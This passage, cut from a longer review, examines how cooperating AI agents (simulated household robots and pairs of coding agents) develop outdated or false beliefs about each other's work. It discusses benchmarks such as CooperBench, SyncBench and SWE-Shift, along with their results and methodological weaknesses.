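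Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report that no kettle was present in the simulator at any step, which is hard to reconcile with the silent pair's score. If the conditions covered three objects in two places each, the silent robots could have met at most two thirds of them without touching a kettle. So the house probably did contain a kettle that the talking robots never found.

The belief about the kettle was false but not outdated, because the kettle had never been in the entryway. Either robot could have discovered the error by going there to look, and the four-legged robot could also have checked its own history, which recorded no action of picking up the kettle. Instead, each robot's confirmation gave the other another reason to believe the claim, although both confirmations came from the same invented message.

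### What the messages mentioned

The researchers sorted every mention by who had seen the thing at the time:

| Who had seen it | Costed channel | Free channel |
|---|---|---|
| Both robots | 110 (22%) | 95 (25%) |
| Only the sender | 59 (12%) | 31 (8%) |
| Only the receiver | 5 (1%) | 4 (1%) |
| Neither | 337 (66%) | 245 (65%) |

In every condition, 60% to 69% of mentions were of things neither robot had seen. Removing those mentions changed the alignment gap from −0.15 to +0.19 on the costed channel and from −0.05 to +0.06 on the free channel. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that talking about real things would align the robots' beliefs, but that invented references cancel the benefit, and that this is why success fell.

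The positive figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they could not have been negative and only their size is informative. If the robots mention only things that at least one of them has seen, a message can add to what their belief sets have in common but not to the union of those sets, so the overlap can only rise or stay the same.

The "neither" row includes plans that name things the robots still have to find, like the bowl in the example, so not everything in it is an invention. In the pineapple task, two of the four names in the robot's most useful message were counted in this row, even though the robot had just put the pineapple on the counter it was describing.

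One reason may be that the records of what the robots had seen were incomplete. On the costed channel, the robots made only about one mention per task of something that the sender alone had seen. For one more shared item to raise the overlap by 0.19, the two robots' sets together would have to contain only about five things, but a simulated house has far more rooms and furniture than that.

The explanation for the drop in success is also uncertain. Success was lower on the free channel than on the costed one, but the alignment gap was closer to zero. If false references caused failures by making the robots' beliefs diverge, the gap should have been further from zero on the free channel. The kettle episode supports the broader idea that invented claims cause failures, but the robots' beliefs agreed in that episode.

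### Repetition on the free channel

When there was no penalty for sending messages, the robots sent strings of almost identical reports that they were stuck and repeatedly announced the same progress. Belief-sensitive messaging fell from −0.085 to −0.232, and for status updates alone it fell from about zero to −0.194.

A robot can score below zero without favouring what its partner already knows, because mentioning things it has not seen also lowers its score. These mentions are included in the total but never count as news, while the baseline covers only things the sender has seen. The published totals allow a rough correction. On the costed channel, they imply that about 20% of what senders had seen was new to the receiver. Among mentions of things the sender had seen, the share was 35% (59 of 169). On the free channel, the two shares were about 31% and 25%. So robots probably favoured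 news on the costed channel but not on the free one. These figures are approximate because the researchers may have averaged the scores over messages instead of pooling the mentions.

The free channel's numbers also cover only a small part of what the robots said. A program found mentions of objects by searching for the simulator's names, such as toy_pineapple_0, so it missed phrases like "the lamp". Dongre and Hakkani-Tür had GPT-4.1 mini reread 60 messages. The program had caught 73% of the mentions that GPT-4.1 mini found on the costed channel, but only 15% on the free one. Most of the missed mentions were of things neither robot had seen, so the researchers consider their estimate of false content conservative. But this class also includes unseen objects that a robot names because they are in the instructions. The claims about the kettle were also in ordinary prose, so the measures mostly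 missed the clearest case of a shared false belief.

### Pairs that benefit from talking

Other models have done better with dialogue on the same benchmark. Zhou, Gan and Cherian (2026), in *LLawCo*, tested four models that could talk instead of acting, as on the costed channel, and then trained each one to cooperate better. These are the success rates:

| Model | No dialogue | Dialogue | Dialogue after training |
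|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Talking hurt the smaller Llama model badly but helped Qwen even before training. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's result therefore doesn't hold for all robots that talk, and may depend on the model and the prompt.

In training, each model reviewed its failed tasks and wrote up to five general rules. One was to keep an accurate record of where objects are and what state they are in. Zhou and colleagues then trained the model on successful tasks that followed the rules, with reasoning that cited the relevant rule at each action. Qwen's success rate was only 0.67 when it was trained the same way without the rules. The silent models had no such training, so the table doesn't show how much of the final advantage came from talking. Zhou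 and colleagues also didn't measure whether the trained robots had more accurate beliefs.

Part of the difficulty may be describing a place in words. In *Communicating about Space* (2026), pairs of models saw a room from different positions and had to combine their views by talking. They were fairly good at recognising an object that both could see, but even leading models did little better than chance at building one consistent map. People's descriptions became more precise as they talked, while the models kept exploring without settling on a shared picture. In *Bridging Blind Spots With Words*, however, Chaudhuri and Ghosh (2026) tested groups of models that exchanged short messages and found that having to use language hurt performance far less than earlier work with pairs had suggested.

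### What it would take to detect an outdated belief

Suppose the four-legged robot tells the humanoid that the apple is on the table, and later carries the apple to the sink. The humanoid's belief is now outdated, so it will look for the apple on the table. None of the five measures changes, because the belief sets record which things a robot has heard of, not where it thinks they are. Both sets contained the apple before the move and still do, since things are only ever added to them.

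The measures also don't single out the message that would fix the problem. If the humanoid has only heard about the apple, a report that the apple is now in the sink counts as news, but so does a repeat of the message that it is on the table. If the humanoid has seen the apple, the report's information novelty for the apple is zero, and belief-sensitive messaging counts the mention as common ground. Some status updates that looked redundant on the free channel could have been useful news of this kind, but the scores would not show it.

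Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's measures use only the names of the entries in the robots' maps, but the maps already contain much of the information a better measure would need. In PARTNR, each entry has a location and may have a state, such as clean or dirty. When a robot puts an object down, the software replaces the object's link to the robot with a link to the furniture.

A version that detects outdated beliefs would also have to record when each piece of information was true and where it came from. Let x be what a robot's entry gives as an object's location or state, let s be the time that the entry describes, and let x*(t) be the true value in the simulator at time t. The belief is outdated now if

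x = x*(s) and x ≠ x*(now),

and it was false from the start if x ≠ x*(s). At step 900, the humanoid's record might look like this:

| Object | Believed location | Source | Time described | True location then | True location now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Living room | Saw it | 150 | Living room | Living room | Current |
| Apple | Table | Partner's message | 300 | Table | Sink | Outdated |
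| Kettle | Entryway | Partner's message | 1 | Kitchen | Kitchen | False from the start |

When a robot stores information from a message, it should record when the sender saw the thing, not when the message arrived. If a robot reports at step 600 what it saw at step 200, the information is already 400 steps old, and the receiver can't account for that unless the message includes the time of the sighting.

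With such a record, researchers could also test whether a robot knows that its partner's belief is outdated. They would identify the things for which the robot's own entry is current and its partner's is outdated, then compare their share of what the robot mentions with their share of everything it knows about. The report about moving the apple would then count in the robot's favor. PARTNR already produces the changes this test needs, since each robot moves things that the other may have seen.

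The record would still have to match what the robot believes. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür assume that a robot believes everything its partner mentions, although it might doubt or ignore a message. Asking the robot where the apple is, or watching where it goes to fetch the apple, would test that assumption.

Two recent systems suggest that robots could use such records themselves. *LookPlanGraph* (2025) describes a robot that updates its map when it finds that an object has moved. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that queries a separate record of what is known and what is uncertain, and reports that this improved the model's decisions when it could see only part of its surroundings. Both systems track the agent's surroundings, not a teammate's beliefs, so the robot that moved the apple would still need another way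 to detect that the humanoid was heading for the table.

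## Two coding agents working on separate copies

The humanoid in the last example could discover its mistake by going to the table and finding the apple gone. Coding agents often can't check this way because, like human programmers, they usually work on separate copies of a program and combine their changes afterwards. An agent that rereads a file sees only its own copy. Unless it has access to its partner's copy, it knows only what its partner tells it about the changes there.

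Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, tested how well agents cooperate under these conditions.

### How the benchmark works

CooperBench has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source code libraries. In each task, two agents each add a different new feature to the same version of a library. The features are small, with reference solutions averaging 52 changed lines, but they affect overlapping code. In 77% of tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict. The researchers also wrote combined solutions that pass all the tests, so every task is possible.

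A run has four steps:

1. Each agent starts in its own container, an isolated computing environment, with its own copy of the code and a description of its own feature only.
2. Both agents work at the same time, taking up to 100 actions each. Either can send the other a message in ordinary language at any point, and the software adds it to the recipient's context before the next step.
3. The software merges the two sets of changes with git, the standard tool for this. Git reports a conflict if both agents changed the same passage. If the ordinary merge doesn't produce working code, the software tries keeping both agents' lines, and then has a small language model tidy up the conflict.
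4. The researchers run the tests for both features on the merged code. The pair succeeds only if all of them pass.

Suppose one agent adds a function to its copy of a file. Its partner read the file at the start and believes it contains no such function. Rereading the file would only confirm this belief, because the partner's own copy still lacks the function. But the belief is outdated for the first agent's copy, and it will be wrong about the merged program.

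### Pairs did worse than single agents

Khatua and colleagues compared pairs with a single agent that had to add both features. These are the success rates:

| Model | One agent, both features | Pair with messages | Pair without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% | 3% |

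The paper reports a success rate of about 25% for GPT-5 pairs and Claude pairs, roughly half that of one agent. The exact counts give slightly smaller relative drops of 42% for GPT-5 and 45% for Claude.

In a version of the study published in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that the best models failed as pairs about half the time even when each agent could complete its own feature alone, so the difficulty of the coding doesn't explain the gap. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same restrictions, while agents solved about three out of ten, which shows that splitting the work doesn't have to lower the success rate this much.

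On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected because more features have to work. If each feature passed independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result (83%), three agents would succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that extra agents also made coordination harder. But the test was small and drew on only three groups of features.

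### Messages about where to edit

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. Their messages reduced conflicts but made no significant difference to the success rate. With git's ordinary merge alone, GPT-5 pairs passed 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. After the two repair steps, they passed 27.9% either way. The messages seem mostly to have prevented conflicts that the repair steps could fix anyway.

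CooperBench's *team harness ablation report*, a later analysis of GPT-5.5 teams, found a higher conflict rate in runs where agents claimed parts of the work early (81%) than in runs where they didn't (71%). Agents may have been more likely to claim parts when they expected a conflict. They could rarely divide the work by file, because in most tasks both features change the same files.

In a task from Jinja, a text-templating library, two agents coordinated their edits and still failed. One had to add a `case_sensitive` option to a function, with a default of False, and the other had to add a `reverse` option to the same function. They exchanged ten messages with more than 3,000 words in total, almost entirely about which lines to edit. To avoid a conflict, the second agent put both options in its own copy, and it reported that `case_sensitive` was True by default. The first agent had mentioned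 that the default should match that of a related function, where it is False, but it didn't correct the second agent's report.

Khatua and colleagues point out that one message stating the right default would have prevented the failure. The second agent's report also gave the first a clear chance to notice its partner's false belief. The belief wasn't outdated, because the default was never meant to be True. The instructions may have contributed to the failure, because they put much more emphasis on preventing merge conflicts, by giving exact file names and line numbers, than on agreeing what the code should do.

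### What went wrong in the failed runs

The researchers first had GPT-5 label the visible symptoms in every failed run. The most common were duplicated work (33.2%) and incompatible designs (29.7%). They then read 50 failed runs themselves and sorted them by underlying cause:

- **Expectation (42%).** An agent had clearly described its work, but its partner proceeded as if that work did not exist.
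- **Commitment (32%).** An agent didn't do what it had promised.
- **Communication (26%).** The agents failed to exchange information they needed, for example because one of them ignored a direct question.

These shares correspond to 21, 16 and 13 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the first share is about 29% to 56%, so wrong expectations may not be the most common cause overall. Assigning a cause also requires judging from a log what an agent assumed. Human labels for the symptoms agreed with GPT-5's on 48 of 50 runs, but that check did not cover the causes.

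The paper's example of a wrong expectation comes from Outlines, a library for working with language models. One agent said it would insert a block into `prompts.py` that defined `GLOBAL_FILTERS`, a registry of functions for modifying text, along with ways to add and remove entries. Its partner, which was changing the same file, said its own code would call the first agent's function `get_global_filters()`, so it knew about the registry and planned to use it. But in the published timeline, both agents added a registry, and the merge failed.

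Khatua and colleagues conclude that the partner didn't use the news to update its beliefs about the other agent's work. But the partner may have known that the registry was coming and written its own only because its copy didn't contain `get_global_filters()`, so any code that called it would crash there. A human programmer might also write a temporary stand-in and delete it before the merge. We can't tell from the log alone whether the partner failed to update its belief or had the right belief and didn't act on it. Asking the partner what the first agent's copy contained, just before it wrote its own registry, would have helped to settle this.

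### Never told, told too late, or told but not updated

An agent can be wrong about its partner's code because nobody told it about the code. In a task from Pillow, an image library, the two agents exchanged no messages, so better reasoning about messages would not have helped. After the merge, the program crashed because one file tried to load a second file that needed the first to have finished loading.

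In other cases one agent sends the relevant information, but it reaches the other too late. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, studied pairs of agents working for different people, mostly without knowing each other's task. The agents had to fetch their messages, and those using Claude Opus 4.8 did so mainly at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit. In CooperBench, the software showed agents their messages automatically, but a message could still arrive after the recipient had written the code it concerned.

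In a task from Click, a library for command-line programs, an agent kept an outdated belief even after being told of the change. Its partner reported that it had renamed the function `edit_file` to `edit_files` and changed it to handle several files. The agent wrote that it would continue with `edit_file` because that was what it could see. In the merged program, a list of files reached code that expected a single name, and the command failed. This is clearer evidence than the registry example because the agent stated what it was relying on.

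The remedy depends on the fault. An agent that never hears of a change needs a partner that reports it, one that hears too late needs faster delivery, and one that ignores the report needs to use it better. Experiments by Mediratta and colleagues give some idea of how much the missing information matters. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 two kinds of task. In one, the requests called for conflicting changes to the same code, but a single solution could satisfy both. In the other, the two pieces of code had to work together, for example by using the same data format.

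| Setting | Conflicting changes: success | Code that must work together: success |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents, aware but unable to talk | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents with messages and each other's full request | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |

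Giving the agents each other's full request almost closed the gap with a single agent. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from information the agents are never given, although the same prompt also told them to solve both problems together. With this prompt, the agents named an agent to take charge of the disputed code in 85% of conversations about conflicting changes, and the share of runs with conflicts fell from 67% to 18%. Runs in which the agents named someone succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others.

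Agreeing on a plan did not guarantee success. In runs with messages, 59% of conversations about conflicting changes reached a concrete agreement, far more than the share of runs that succeeded. Some pairs agreed on a correct design and then failed because they changed details such as quotation marks or the order of imports, or because each agent left the merging to the other.

### The trust paradox

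Khatua and colleagues offer a hypothesis, which they call the trust paradox, for why agents disregard what their partners tell them. Training makes models cautious about claims they can't verify, since a user may be trying to mislead them, but working on separate copies requires them to trust such claims. If a partner reports adding code at line 50, the agent will still find the old code at line 50 of its own copy. An agent that trusts its own copy over its partner's report will keep its outdated belief.

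It fits the Click example well, but too much trust can also cause failures, as it did when the household robots agreed about the kettle. In one run, a coding agent reported with a tick mark that it had added two inputs to a function. Its partner didn't question this, and after the merge only one of the inputs was there. Since some reports are false, an agent has good reason to doubt them.

To test the hypothesis, researchers could send agents the same reports but let only some of them look at their partner's copy. If distrust is the problem, access should help most when the report is true and the agent would otherwise have ignored it. Adding some false reports would show whether an agent had become better at judging reports or just more willing to believe them. They could also ask the agent after each report what its partner's copy now contains. An agent that distrusts the report should describe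 the old code. If it describes the new code correctly and then duplicates it anyway, distrust isn't the explanation. Comparing a model before and after the training that supposedly makes it cautious would test whether that training causes the distrust.

CooperBench has since reported that pairs with a "trust prompt" passed 32% of tasks, compared with 20% for pairs with a shared document. This only compares the two interventions, so it doesn't show whether either was better than the ordinary prompt.

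### What successful pairs did

Successful pairs made specific plans and confirmed them. In a task from LlamaIndex, a library for connecting language models to data, one agent said it would change lines 68–84 of a file. Its partner replied that it would leave those lines alone and insert its own function after line 84. In another run, an agent saw that the two plans might overlap and proposed two complete ways to divide the work, and its partner chose one. Each proposal specified which agent would add a line that both features needed.

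Khatua and colleagues describe this behaviour as rare and unprompted, but their prompt explicitly asked for one part of it, the exact line ranges. They also say that such ranges make conflicts impossible, which is too strong, because Git can report a conflict when two edits are next to each other, as the paper's account of the Jinja task implies. Line numbers can also go out of date. If an agent inserts 20 lines near the top of a file, everything below moves down in its copy but not in its partner's.

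The researchers recommend that agents make commitments their partners can check. For example, an agent might paste the exact first line of a function it has written so that its partner knows how to call it. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* lists their other suggestions, including regular checks that the code fits together and screen sharing between agents. Pasted code is precise, but it is still only a message and may not match the sender's file. A test that the partner can run on the real code is more reliable.

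CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) tried such tests with GPT-5.5. The first agent completed its feature and wrote a check for it. The second then started from the first agent's code and had to keep the check passing while it added its own feature. Successes rose from five to eight on 14 pairs of features where the second agent had often broken the first one's work, but fell from nine to eight on a second set of 14 and from five to four on a third set of ten. Across all three sets, there were 19 successes without the checks and 20 with them. The gain on the first set is also less convincing because the developers designed the method after studying failures on that set.

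The second agent could see the first one's code, so this didn't test promises between agents working on separate copies. When agents worked in parallel on the same 14 pairs, adding checks and a repair step raised successes only from two to three.

### Newer models with access to each other's code

The CooperBench team also gave GPT-5.5 agents several ways to share their work. In one setting, a git server let each agent download and merge the other's changes. In another, a lead agent and a second agent had a shared folder and task list, and the lead combined the results. CooperBench ran each setting once on the same 50 pairs of features:

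| Setting | Successful pairs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Two agents with messages only | 13 |
| One agent | 24 |
| Two agents with a git server | 28 |
| Lead and second agent, shared folder and task list | 31 |
| The same team without the task list | 20 |
| The same team without the shared folder | 15 |

With messages alone, the newer model still did far worse in pairs than on its own. Sharing code made the biggest difference, which fits the idea that agents struggle to keep track of work they can't see. The result doesn't show that distrust was the reason, because a shared copy also gives agents details that nobody put in a message and lets them fix a bad merge before submitting. When CooperBench (2026) repeated the comparison on the full set of tasks, the team with a lead succeeded 61% of the time, a single agent 56%, and pairs with a git server 51%.

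Agents also have to use the access they are given. Notes on changes to the benchmark's software (ProKil, 2026, *docs*) describe a run in which both agents downloaded their partner's changes but neither merged them, and the combined code didn't run. After the developers rewrote the prompt to say that merging was required, both agents merged in the next run. In about a third of the full-set runs with a git server, the two agents submitted identical code. Identical code can be a success if each agent has merged both features, but CooperBench also describes pairs that copied each other until only one feature was left.

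An agent may see its partner's edits but misunderstand their purpose. Mediratta and colleagues had agents work one after the other and showed some of them a history of who had made each edit. The second agent overwrote the first one's work in 30% of handovers with the history, compared with 15% without it. Agents with the history often took their partner's edits for failed attempts at their own task and replaced them, while agents without it sometimes treated the same code as an existing part of the program and built on it.

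## Coding agents that return to a codebase others have changed

The agents in CooperBench fell behind each other while working on separate copies of a codebase. An agent can also fall behind a single shared one if others change it while the agent is busy. *SyncMind* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls such an agent out of sync and introduces a benchmark, SyncBench, to test whether agents can recover.

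### What counts as out of sync

Let Sₖ be the true state of the codebase at time k, and Bₖ what the agent believes about it. An agent that started its task at an earlier time i is out of sync at time k if any of these conditions holds:

- **Knowledge gap:** someone made an update between i and k that the agent doesn't know about.
- **State mismatch:** Bₖ ≠ Sₖ.
- **Task failure:** work based on Bₖ doesn't achieve what the agent intended in Sₖ.

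The definition is very broad because meeting any one condition is enough. An agent counts as out of sync if it missed a corrected typo in a comment, or if it invented a file name, even though no update caused that mistake. The benchmark is narrower because its tasks are meant to combine a missed update, a mismatch and a failure.

To recover, an agent has to find the cause of the mismatch, learn what the missed update contained, and revise its belief to match the codebase.

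### Building a test from a project's history

Guo and colleagues took their cases from 21 popular Python projects, whose past versions are all on record. They built each case in four steps:

1. Take the current version of a project, which passes its unit tests (short programs that each check one part of the code).
2. Choose one function and go back through its older versions until one of them makes the tests fail when placed in the otherwise current project.
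3. Leave the old version in place. It stands for the agent's outdated belief, and the current version stands for the truth.
4. Give an agent the project and the log of failed tests, and ask it to fix the error.

For example, in Requests, a library for fetching web pages, a function that prepares connections now takes four inputs, but an older version took two. With the older version in place, 131 of the 329 tests fail.

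In half the cases, called Caller, the outdated function is in the test code. In the other half, called Callee, it is in the code that the tests import, so the agent may have to trace the failure through several files. The method produced 24,332 cases, of which 8,461 passed quality checks. The researchers used 300 of these in their evaluation to limit costs. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) studies a task similar to the Caller cases, in which agents such as Claude Code update a project's tests after its code has changed.

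In these cases, the outdated information is in the files. The agent starts with an empty context and has never seen the old function, so it has no outdated belief to give up. That makes the task easier than a real return to a changed codebase, where old text in the agent's context can compete with the new. But the task is harder in another way, because the file still contains the old version. A returning agent can usually reread a changed file and see the new one, whereas here the agent has to work out from the tests and the surrounding code what the function should now do.

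### Two tasks from start to finish

An agent has 30 turns and an imaginary budget of $1,000. It can explore and edit the code for free. Submitting a solution costs $100, and the agent must name the file and function it changed. In the collaborative version, it can also pay $100 to ask a question.

In a case from spaCy, a text-processing library, the log showed that the function `ensure_path` used an undefined name, `basestring_`. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working alone, opened the file identified in the log and added a definition of the missing name. It submitted this fix on turn 5 and failed. It then rewrote the function to check for text or bytes instead, searched for other uses of the old name, and passed on turn 11.

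In a case from Scrapy, a library for collecting data from websites, GPT-4o could ask a collaborator for help. It asked only where the function `urlparse_cached` was defined. The collaborator didn't know, but GPT-4o found the function on the next turn with a simple search. After several wrong repairs, it found that the outdated code gave plain text to a function that expected a different kind of object, and it passed on turn 19.

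| Measure | Calculation over all tasks | spaCy | Scrapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of tasks where the repaired code gives the same test results as the current version | Success | Success |
| Localisation accuracy | Share of tasks where the agent names the right file, or the right function | Both right | Both right |
| Conditional success rate | Successes among tasks with the right file or function, divided by the number of such tasks | Success | Success |
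| Assistance-seeking rate | Turns spent asking, divided by all turns | Not allowed to ask | 1/19 = 5.3% |
| Time used | Turns taken, divided by turns allowed | 11/30 = 36.7% | 19/30 = 63.3% |
| Budget used | Money spent, divided by the budget | $200/$1,000 = 20% | $900/$1,000 = 90% |

Guo and colleagues call the last two measures efficiency, although lower values are better. The budget figure for Scrapy is misleading because GPT-4o paid for eight submissions, five of which were messages that only described what it had found or planned to do next. The software treated those messages as failed solutions. Without those charges, GPT-4o would have spent $400.

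The spaCy repair also shows that an agent can succeed without an accurate belief about the code. Claude said that its function now handled bytes, but the function passes them to Python's `Path`, which doesn't accept them. The tests evidently never pass bytes to the function.

### Results for 2024 models

The researchers tested seven models, all from 2024 and all far behind today's best:

| Model | Found the function, alone | Success when it found the function, alone | Success, alone | Success, with a collaborator |
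|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.0% | 53.4% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.0% | 50.1% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 42.9% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 35.0% | 20.9% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.3% | 34.5% | 16.3% | 19.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.4% | 50.0% | 28.2% | 33.7% |

Claude solved 28.18% of its tasks when working alone. All its overall scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 181, and 28.18% doesn't match a whole number out of 300, so Claude probably attempted fewer tasks than the other models. It was also by far the most expensive model, at $1.73 per task compared with an average of $0.56. If it attempted 181 tasks, it solved 51 alone and 61 with a collaborator, and some of its lead could come from an easier selection of tasks.

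Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini repaired about half of the functions they found, a rate as good as Claude's. But Llama found only 15 functions in 300 tasks, and those were probably the easiest, so its rate doesn't show that it was as good as Claude at repairs. DeepSeek found many more functions but repaired only about a fifth of them.

The turn limit also held some models back. Claude used 83% of its turns on average, even though it could stop as soon as it succeeded. Raising the limit from 30 to 50 turns increased Llama 3.1 70B's success rate when working alone from 2.7% to 7.3%, but the smaller Llama 3.1 model's rate hardly changed.

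### Asking a colleague who knows the answer

The collaborator was another language model, which had the old function, the current version and the error log, and was told to answer only what the agent asked. Guo and colleagues call it "know-everything", but it didn't have the rest of the codebase, which is probably why it couldn't answer GPT-4o's question about Scrapy.

All seven models did better when they could ask the collaborator, by 0.34 to 5.52 percentage points. If the collaborator made no difference, all seven would change in the same direction only about one time in 64, so the benefit is probably real. But it was small. The largest gain, Claude's, was about ten tasks.

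The researchers conclude that the models were unwilling to collaborate, because none spent more than 4.86% of its turns asking for help. But Claude took about 24.5 turns per task, so 4.86% is about 1.2 questions per task, and one good question can be enough. In one run, an agent asked at the start which function was out of date and where it was, and the collaborator told it both. DeepSeek is a better example of reluctance, because it asked only about one question for every three tasks, despite a tip in the prompt that asking could "definitely help".

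The cost of asking a question doesn't seem to explain the reluctance to ask, since halving or doubling it barely changed how often the two Llama 3.1 models asked. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) focuses on whether agents know when to ask for help, which is a better question than how often they ask.

Finding the outdated function also doesn't guarantee a successful repair. With a collaborator, GPT-4o found the right function in 34.7% of tasks, up from 9.3% without one, but succeeded in only 8%. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini complete written instructions for each repair, and it succeeded 86.3% of the time, so even a weak model could usually write the code when told exactly what to write. The test doesn't show how much the model could gain by asking questions, because it would first have to work out what to ask.

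The researchers also report that agents with a larger share of high-quality questions did better. But they classed a question as high-quality if it led to a successful recovery, so this result is nearly true by definition.

### Diagnosis more than noticing

Every SyncBench task starts with a log of failed tests, which shows the agent that something is wrong. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether the agent can diagnose and repair the failure, rather than whether it would detect on its own that its beliefs were outdated. The construction method can also produce cases where the old function passes the tests but gives different output, so no error message would prompt the agent to look again. The researchers left these cases out.

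Diagnosis can be very easy or quite hard, depending on the log's detail. The log for spaCy gave the file, line and function, but the one for Pylint, a tool that checks code for mistakes, cut off each error message after one letter at most. Claude spent 30 turns reading files and trying to edit five of them, but never ran a failing test to see the full message. The prompt's warning that running all the tests would be "very unwise" may have contributed.

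### Newer models and changes during a task

Two benchmarks from 2026 test newer models on changes that happen while the agent is working. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) has a simulated user edit the code an agent is working on. These edits lowered the average success rate across nine models by 7.7 percentage points. The strongest models' rates fell only slightly, from 85.2% to 83.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 80.5% to 79.2% for GPT-5.5.

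These edits were deliberately wrong, however, so the agent had to overrule them. In 63.3% of the failures that Tan and colleagues examined, the agent had left the user's faulty code in place. In SyncBench, the others' changes are right and the agent has to adapt to them. An agent therefore can't handle both kinds of situation by always deferring to other people's code or always trusting its own version.

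In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used changes that the agent should accept or work around. They let an agent begin a task, saved everything, and continued from that point twice, with and without a change. Comparing the two runs separates the effect of the change from the difficulty of the task, which SyncBench can't do. They tested 17 systems on 120 scenarios, introducing each change at nine points. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 67.35% of the time without a change and 24.79% with one. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 62.01% to 18.33%.

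Part of this drop comes from stricter scoring. After a change, an agent must also preserve other people's valid work and, in some scenarios, check the current state again before finishing. In one family of ten scenarios, the agent's evidence describes an earlier state, so it must obtain new evidence. None of the 17 systems succeeded in any of these scenarios both with and without the change. Since such different systems all scored zero, the check may require a step that they had no reason to think necessary. In a case from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the original task checks but failed partly because it hadn't rechecked the source of evidence after its edits.

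The systems did better in the family where a collaborator changes related code. GPT-6 Astra succeeded both with and without the change in 57.3% of these cases, compared with 20.3% overall. Success here depends on more than having the right belief. In a case from Django, a framework for building websites, a collaborator added a way to control when certain database operations could be combined. GPT-5.6 Sol knew about the addition, because it used it at first, but later removed it while fixing the original problem. All 39 of the original tests still passed, and SyncBench judges success by the tests alone, so it could miss damage like this.

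Huang and colleagues also tried to help five of the systems by announcing the change, then adding a fresh reading of the current state, and finally removing the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the rate of success both with and without the change by 6 to 9 points, but only to between 11% and 18%. Removing the old conversation gave the largest gain in four of the five systems, as you would expect if old observations compete with new ones in a model's context. But a shorter conversation also leaves more of the fixed amount of text each agent can process, and raising that limit improved scores by itself, so some of the gain may have come from the extra room.

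## Agents that keep using file contents after the file has changed

In SWE-Shift, removing the conversation from before a change helped most systems, but it also removed everything else in that conversation. A more selective repair would find and fix only the outdated observation. Liu and colleagues, who described the online shop with the changed free-shipping threshold, built a system called Concord to do this for files. In their tests, three recent models working without help gave the right answer only about half the time when a file changed just after they had read it.

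### When an observation is stale

Before step t, an agent's context consists of its prompt p and all its earlier actions and their results:

C(t) = (p, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

If action i reads a resource R, such as a file, the observation oᵢ is whatever R contained at that moment, written readᵢ(R). Liu and colleagues call this observation stale at a later step j if it is still in the context but differs from a fresh reading:

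oᵢ ∈ C(j) and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

In the shop, the free-shipping threshold of 100 that the agent read becomes stale once the file changes it to 50, but this does no harm until the agent refuses free shipping on an order of 60.

A program can check for stale observations by comparing two pieces of text, but a stale observation is not the same as an outdated belief. If the agent rereads the file and finds 50, its first reading is still in the context and still stale, although the agent may now believe the right figure. Conversely, if the agent notes that an order of 60 is charged for shipping and the software then deletes the original reading to save space, no stale observation remains, but the note is still wrong.

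### A file altered and then restored

The test has 40 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer combines facts from several documents. Each run has four steps:

1. The researchers save the documents as files and replace one or more of the facts the answer depends on with plausible false ones, such as a different year or name.
2. The agent searches and reads the files.
3. As soon as an altered sentence has entered the agent's context, a program restores the original sentence in the file.
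4. The agent answers, and the researchers compare its answer with the original one.

This makes the agent's belief about the file outdated.

Liu and colleagues compared four conditions. Some agents got no help. Others got a one-line alert in the next tool result that the file had been modified. A third group had a tool that showed the old and new lines together, and couldn't submit an answer until they had seen the latest comparison. In the last condition, Concord repaired the context automatically. As a control, the same models answered the questions with unaltered files.

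| Model | Condition | Right answers out of 40 | Average steps | Tokens for all 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Files never altered | 40 | 3.03 | 285,417 |
| | No help | 20 | 4.40 | 589,720 |
| | Alert | 26 | 4.33 | 609,750 |
| | Forced comparison | 36 | 7.10 | 1,079,420 |
| | Concord | 40 | 4.03 | 502,596 |
| GLM 5.2 | Files never altered | 40 | 3.70 | 219,753 |
| | No help | 15 | 4.68 | 408,511 |
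| | Alert | 23 | 4.65 | 430,712 |
| | Forced comparison | 31 | 6.73 | 663,430 |
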